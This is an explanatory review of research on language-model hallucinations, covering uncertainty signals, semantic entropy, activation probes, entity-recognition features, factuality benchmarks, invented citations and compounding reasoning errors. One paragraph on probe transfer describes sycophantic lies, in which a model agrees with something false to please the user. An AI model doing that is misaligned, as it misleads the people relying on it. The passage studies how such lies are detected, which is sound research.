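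A model could learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly by learning which questions are hard in general, without any information about itself. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions relied at least partly on information specific to the model.

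Software reads P(True), a probability, from the model's output, but users normally see only the text the model writes. Confidence expressed in words can be much less informative. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate answers to factual questions on several numerical scales. These ratings performed poorly, and P(True) worked substantially better. They note that verbal ratings have mainly been effective on reasoning tasks. Training also affects verbal confidence, which improved with the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used. An uninformative verbal rating is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal signal of error.

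### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A language model then compared the answers, and two went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is

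SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where x is the question, the sum runs over the meanings c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of all the wordings with meaning c. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x), and this works about as well.

Suppose that ten answers fall 7, 2 and 1 into three meanings. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

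An entropy calculated from the meanings of ten answers would be 0 if they all meant the same thing and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. If all ten were worded differently, an entropy calculated from the wordings would be 2.30 in both cases.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions.

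Longer texts need an extra step because a second biography of the same person may simply cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. *Reliability Scales Inversely* adapts the method by taking 25 other responses to the same prompt and measuring how evenly they divide among supporting a claim, contradicting it and doing neither.

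Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

More fundamentally, the method misses any error a model repeats consistently. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical right ones. In the example with three meanings, the score would be 0.80 whether the correct meaning was the one with seven answers or the one with a single answer. The same limit applies to any detector that relies only on agreement, including the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for confabulations, and say that learned misconceptions and systematic reasoning failures need other methods.

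Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a simple classifier to predict the semantic entropy from the model's activations. The classifier probably still predicts low entropy for errors that the model repeats, because it learns to predict how much the answers vary, not whether they are correct.

### Probes on internal activations

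A classifier of this kind is called a probe, and it can also learn to predict correctness directly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes for four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They had each model answer a set of questions, marked the answers right or wrong, and recorded the activations at a chosen layer and token. These form a list of several thousand numbers, h. The probe computes

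probability of being correct = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the marked answers, and the researchers then test the probe on new questions. The language model itself does not change.

Earlier studies usually took the activations from the last token of the question or the response. Orgad and colleagues took them from the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for the assistant versions of the two models.

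| Detector | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

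The activations contain information about correctness that asking the model does not reveal. The third row shows that some of this information is present before the model writes anything. This early information can only be about whether the model is likely to answer correctly, since there is no answer yet to judge.

To see which errors probes can recognize, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of responses. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The errors that semantic entropy misses are therefore also hard for a probe to recognize.

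The researchers also used the probe to choose one of the 30 answers. This hardly helped when the model was usually right. When the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, or split between a right and a wrong answer, accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. In these cases the probe picked up a signal of correctness that the model did not fully use in its ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training to predict likely text may favor a common answer over a correct one.

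### Correct answers that a model encodes but does not give

A probe can recognize that an answer is doubtful even if the model contains no information about the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used a stricter test in their 2025 study. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

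The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, such as a probe's output. If an internal score gives a higher average K than every external one, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

They tested three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored the candidates.

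| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

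The probe ranked both correct answers first, although the model was far more likely to write "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe gave every candidate a probability below one half, so as a detector with a cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Averaged over the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

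Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe with the models' top answers as correct examples and answers sampled at a high temperature as wrong ones, so it might have learned to tell likely answers from unlikely ones instead of correct from wrong. This cannot explain the whole result, because the probe ranked answers better than the models' own probabilities did and favored some answers that the models almost never wrote.

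Hidden knowledge was difficult to turn into better answers. The models' most likely answer was correct on 21.2% of questions, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of questions, but the probe chose a wrong answer on almost half of these. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a probe would not be expected to favor.

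### Detecting errors while a model writes

A probe uses only activations that the model already computes, so it can run during generation. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity, such as a made-up name. The training data label each entity in a text as supported or unsupported, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Software could use these scores to flag a doubtful name as soon as it appears.

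The method covers entities, which are easier to check than complete claims. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an entity has clear boundaries, while a claim often can't be checked until the sentence is finished. That study replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. A detector could still miss a false sentence that combines real names, and it reacts only after the model has begun to write the error. Preventing the error requires a signal that affects whether the model answers or abstains.

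### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features because many correspond to recognizable properties of the text.

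The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The feature for unknown entities responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

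To test whether these features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations while the assistant version of the model was answering:

new activations = old activations + α·d

Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. The researchers asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. When they altered the model so that nothing could write in the "unknown" direction, it declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

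The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and that post-training connected it to declining to answer. Later parts of the model normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and strengthening the "unknown" feature also reduced this attention.

The signal had less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features shifted the answer only slightly. Among questions the model answered instead of declining, a different feature, which is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

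Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study on its Transformer Circuits Thread. As a base model, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a person. The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features contributed to the apology. These features seemed to be active by default in conversations between a user and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball".

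Interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question suppressed the refusal, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can cause a confident error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The features for known entities were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once they were substantially weakened. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention. Whether it answered evidently depended partly on whether the name was familiar, although the question was about a paper.

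The interventions show that these features can change behavior, but not that they normally control it. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's activations by about twice their usual size, and the Transformer Circuits Thread study also needed very strong changes. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, so the identified circuit is only part of the explanation. A forum post, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. Training could leave the two separate if it never rewarded the model for connecting them.

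### Whether probes transfer to new topics and models

A probe that detected truth in general should work on topics it had not seen in training. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the others. Most of these probes scored above chance, but they rarely outperformed a detector that used only the model's output scores. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, than between tasks that need different ones, such as answering factual questions and judging the sentiment of reviews. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness for different skills, rather than a single signal for truth.

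In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with something false to please the user. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. This shows that a broadly useful direction exists in the activations, but the probe might still fail on a kind of falsehood missing from its training data. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in assistants, so post-training may have moved these signals further apart.

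A probe can also learn something that merely coincides with truth in its training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. Probes on layers 4 to 10 classified almost all the original statements correctly and almost all the negated ones incorrectly. They had apparently learned to detect whether the subject and the fact belonged together. Probes on the middle layers worked on both versions, so testing only the original statements could not have shown which layers contained the more reliable signal.

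Studies of hallucination detectors based on individual neurons seem to conflict. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained on one domain did not generalize to others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that detectors for Gemma 3 4B transferred between all three question sets tested. One trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions people had typed into Google. All three sets contain questions with short factual answers, which may explain why the two papers' results differ. In its review of this literature, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging, although training on varied data helps.

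Error detectors seem to transfer more easily between models than between datasets. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested its detector on text from models left out of training, and the average score fell only from 0.840 to 0.808. Training on one dataset and testing on another had a larger effect, with scores of 0.744 in one direction and 0.634 in the other. For models that process images as well as text, *HalluWord* (2026) learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's without error labels. With this mapping, a probe built for one of six models worked on the other five with an average F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of about 85%.

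Some of these detectors do not read the activations of the model that made the error. In the *HalluWord* experiment, all six models processed the same prepared answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs finished text through a separate observer model and probes the observer's activations. When trained on one collection, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in another, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Such a detector can be useful, but its success is not evidence that the model that wrote the text had any internal signal of its error. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) makes a related distinction within a single model, proposing that some of what a probe detects depends on information flowing from the question and some comes from the generated answer alone.

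### Truth and familiarity

The errors about Karpathy and the negated statements suggest that a signal can track familiarity instead of truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

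An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is an example, since text about Obama often mentions Chicago. If the change was smaller, the error counted as unassociated, as when a model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

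| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

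Assuming bell curves, as before, the best Llama probe could catch 80% of the unassociated errors while flagging about 11% of correct answers. To catch 80% of the associated errors, it would have to flag 56% of correct answers.

The last row is a reason for caution about many reports of truth signals. Page views contain no information about the model's activations or its answer, but they detected unassociated errors almost as well as some of the probes. A probe can therefore score well on an ordinary set of questions just by detecting obscure subjects. Most test errors may be unassociated, as 84% of Llama's were. Among the most popular subjects, however, associated errors made up 14% of all answers and unassociated ones 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that is harder to detect.

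Associated errors are defined as errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, which explains some of their overlap with correct answers. Cheang and colleagues reply that the two also look alike in measurements that the definition does not use, such as the strength of the activations on the subject's name. Their probes still did somewhat better than chance on associated errors, so the activations may also contain a weak signal of whether an answer is true.

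The experiment on hidden knowledge gives better evidence of such a signal. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain why the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". The more common association cannot explain it either, because B58 is more often associated with BMW. Both results can be true if models encode some facts that their answers don't reflect, while the strongest and most easily detected signal is whether they have learned much about the subject.

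This difference limits how well training can use the signal. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the fine-tuned model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Rewards for abstaining are therefore likely to work better on guesses about obscure people than on familiar-sounding errors about famous people. For the familiar-sounding errors, they recommend checking the answer against an outside source.

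## Do factual errors become rarer as models improve?

A model can make fewer factual errors by learning more facts or by declining more questions. Tests of factual accuracy reward these two changes differently. Their results mostly show that recent models know more than earlier ones, but which model makes fewer errors can vary from test to test.

### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of the first large tests, suggested that bigger models would be worse. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because a model that imitates web text more closely also repeats its myths more often.

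The test's design contributed to this result. The researchers selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and they counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well without saying anything useful. The trend also did not last. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after post-training. Post-training is well suited to correcting misconceptions because the training text usually contains the correct answer too.

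OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) tests rarer facts. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the first results, GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, while the smaller GPT-4o mini got 9% right and 91% wrong. Among the Claude 3 models, however, the large Opus made more errors than the small Haiku because it attempted far more questions. Opus got 24% right and 37% wrong, while Haiku got 5% right and 20% wrong and did not attempt the rest.

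Scores have since risen a lot. In the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the SimpleQA questions right and about 28% wrong. In 2025, Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that removes duplicates and questions with unreliable answers, and balances the topics.

### Why the measures disagree

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 24 wrong, and declines 16. Model B gets 45 right, gets 6 wrong, and declines 49.

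| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 60% | 45% | A |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2 × right / (all questions + attempted) | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / all questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10.9% | B |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 36 | 39 | B |
| Errors among attempted answers | wrong / attempted | 29% | 12% | B |

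The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. The net score uses a penalty of 1, but model B would lead at any penalty above 0.83. At a penalty of 3, model B would score 27 and model A would score −12. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are false. The rate can also rise when the number of errors stays the same. If model B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would have 65 right, 6 wrong and 29 declined. It would be more useful, but its hallucination rate would rise from 10.9% (6 of 55) to 17.1% (6 of 35).

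### Current results on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes these measures for current models. Its main factual test covers 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which are based on authoritative academic and industry sources. Models answer from memory, without web search.

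The firm introduced version 1.1 on October 27, 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the update dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The new set has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

The table shows Artificial Analysis' results on version 1.1. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) gives the figures for the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the scores for Claude Fable 5.2. The last two columns and the figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

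| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 57%* | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65–79%* | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65%* | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

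The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects its place in the accuracy ranking, second only to Fable 5.2 and therefore above Opus 5.5.

Among these five models, higher accuracy mostly goes with a higher hallucination rate. The two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly than the others but decline most of the questions they cannot answer. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong.

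A model can have a low rate without being capable. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, third-lowest at 8%. On version 1, it listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B lowest, at 1%. More reasoning also does not necessarily reduce the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The measure also affects developers' incentives. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a ranking, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of its 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Unlike most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, this ranking penalizes errors. But a model can lose points by learning new answers. Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 of the 15 points. If it learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer, its accuracy would rise to 80%, its hallucination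 rate would rise to 60%, and it would earn 10.00. The net score does not have this flaw, because each new correct answer adds a point.

### Web search and longer answers

Many assistants can search the web, which greatly reduces errors on short questions. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA with search, up from 38% without it. GPT-4o mini scored 88%, up from 9%. Search nearly eliminated the difference between the two models, as one would expect if most of their errors came from missing facts. SimpleQA is close to a best case for search, though, because its answers are short and easy to find on a web page.

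*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in longer conversations on subjects where errors can have serious consequences. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Half of the research questions are about well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half are about niche papers with 5 to 30. The programming questions test whether models invent software packages and functions, among other things.

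The models have to cite sources for their factual claims, and a judging model searches for those sources and checks whether they support the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. These rates measure unsupported content in the answers, so they are not comparable with those on AA-Omniscience. The models tested are from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

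When models used search, their remaining errors were often claims that the cited source did not support. A search engine can supply a real document, but the model can still misread it or add details from memory. Search therefore prevents invented sources better than it prevents false descriptions of real ones.

### Invented references in published papers

References are useful for studying errors outside the laboratory because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Better models invent fewer references under the same conditions. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews. Works that did not exist made up 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's.

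The number of invented references in published research has nevertheless risen. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. References to nonexistent works increased sharply after language models came into wide use, and the study estimated that there were about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025.

These findings are compatible because the number of false references in print depends not only on how often models invent them, but also on how many authors use models and how many check the results. If models invented references a third as often but authors used them ten times as much, the total would more than triple. The count is therefore good evidence that invented references have become a larger problem for science, but weak evidence about any particular model's error rate, since authors rarely say which model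 they used or whether it could search.

### How reliable the scores are

Errors in a test's answer key matter most for the models with the fewest errors. Suppose that 3% of the official answers are wrong, roughly OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, and that a model gives the true answer to half of those questions. The grader will then mark 1.5% of the model's answers wrong even though they are right. Those answers would be a small share of the recorded errors for a model marked wrong on 20% of questions, but they could be most of them for Gemini 4 Argon, which is marked wrong on about 2%.

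Argon's scores on two versions of AA-Omniscience suggest that faulty questions can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on version 1. A month later, on version 1.1, the figures were 48% and 4%. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of questions to 2%, while GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Correcting faulty questions would help a cautious model most, because those questions cause a larger share of its apparent errors. But the update changed many questions at once, and Google may also have changed the model, so the cause is uncertain.

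Models also grade the responses. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with the official answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. This is fairly easy when the answer is a name or a number. Grading is harder on HalluHard, where the judge has to find a source and decide whether it supports a claim, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes by the judge.

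Contamination is another concern, because a model trained on a test's questions may have memorized the answers. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, which makes recent gains on it harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and removed the 600 it had published with version 1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This suggests that contamination did not inflate the public scores at launch, but that could change once developers have had time to train on the new public questions.

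A model's errors also depend on how the prompt is worded. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked models the same questions with different prompt wordings and often found inconsistent results, with over 50% inconsistency on some tests, including the medical test Med-HALT. A model can have the same overall error rate on two versions of a prompt but get different questions wrong. A test score is therefore better evidence of how often a model errs than of which facts it has learned. Instructions can also change the overall error rate, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the open-rubric experiment.

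The gap between the Gemini models and the others is far too large for chance to explain. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions once, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for accuracy. For the hallucination rate, the margin is 3 or 4 points when a model misses a third or fewer of the questions.

### Which errors have fallen, and for which models

Models know more than they did a year ago. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1 of its reliability benchmark in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, at about 40%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then scored 14 points higher. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same version, at 67%.

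Factual errors were initially slower to decline. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro later became the fourth exception. It answered many more questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was just as likely to guess when it could not, and both models had a hallucination rate of 88%.

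That changed during 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate of Google's next model was 38 percentage points lower. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The table uses the published accuracy and hallucination rates to divide each model's responses on version 1 into three groups.

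| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 63% | 19% | 18% |

The error rate of Google's models fell from 40% to 8% without any gain in accuracy, so the whole improvement came from declining more questions. OpenAI's models halved their errors, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from declining. These results support the incentive view, since they show that developers can remove many errors without teaching the model any new facts. They also suggest that models have enough information about their own uncertainty to decline many of the questions they would have answered wrongly. If Argon had declined at random, it would have lost correct answers at about the same rate as wrong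 ones.

Anthropic's models improved in a different way. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong on version 1, and Fable 5.2 got 79% right and 12% wrong on version 1.1. Both declined or partly answered about 9% of the questions. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but easier questions probably don't explain the improvement, since most models scored lower on the new version. Fable 5.2 appears to make fewer errors mainly because it knows more, which fits the optimistic view. It still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.

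Progress is also uneven from one release to the next. On version 1.1, the hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The number of wrong answers may not have risen, though. If accuracy had gone from 63% to 69%, for example, about 18% of all responses would have been wrong for both models. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% of questions incorrectly, compared with 2% for Argon, but its accuracy was 10 points higher. When Artificial Analysis published those results in late October, only selected users had access to either Gemini model.

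None of these tests separates guesses about obscure subjects from false associations with familiar ones. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline to answer, it withheld far more of the guesses than of the false associations. If larger models behave the same way, a higher proportion of a model's remaining errors will look just like its correct answers as it becomes more cautious.

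## Do reasoning failures persist in current models?

A model can avoid many factual errors by declining to answer, but that is a poor remedy for reasoning failures, because the model already has everything it needs to answer. According to a common argument, reasoning failures will persist in long answers however good models become. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a chain of 100 steps has no errors only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

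### Whether errors compound

If a model has an error rate of e per step, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that gives every correct step a probability of 0.99 has a low loss of 0.01 nats per step, but most of its 100-step chains contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to *Faith and Fate* (2023), which derives formal versions of it.

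The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate of s when each step is right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step makes the feasible task ten times as long, about 693 steps, even though an improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short questions.

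The main reply to the argument is that steps are not independent, since a model can check its work and revise it. If a model with a 1% error rate caught and corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. Steps also differ in importance. Arbuzov and colleagues propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and that the model never gets the others wrong. It then has an 82% chance of being right, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the same 1% risk. But success still falls exponentially with length unless key tokens become a smaller share of longer answers. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis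 and have not measured it.

Models can also make more errors when each step depends on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

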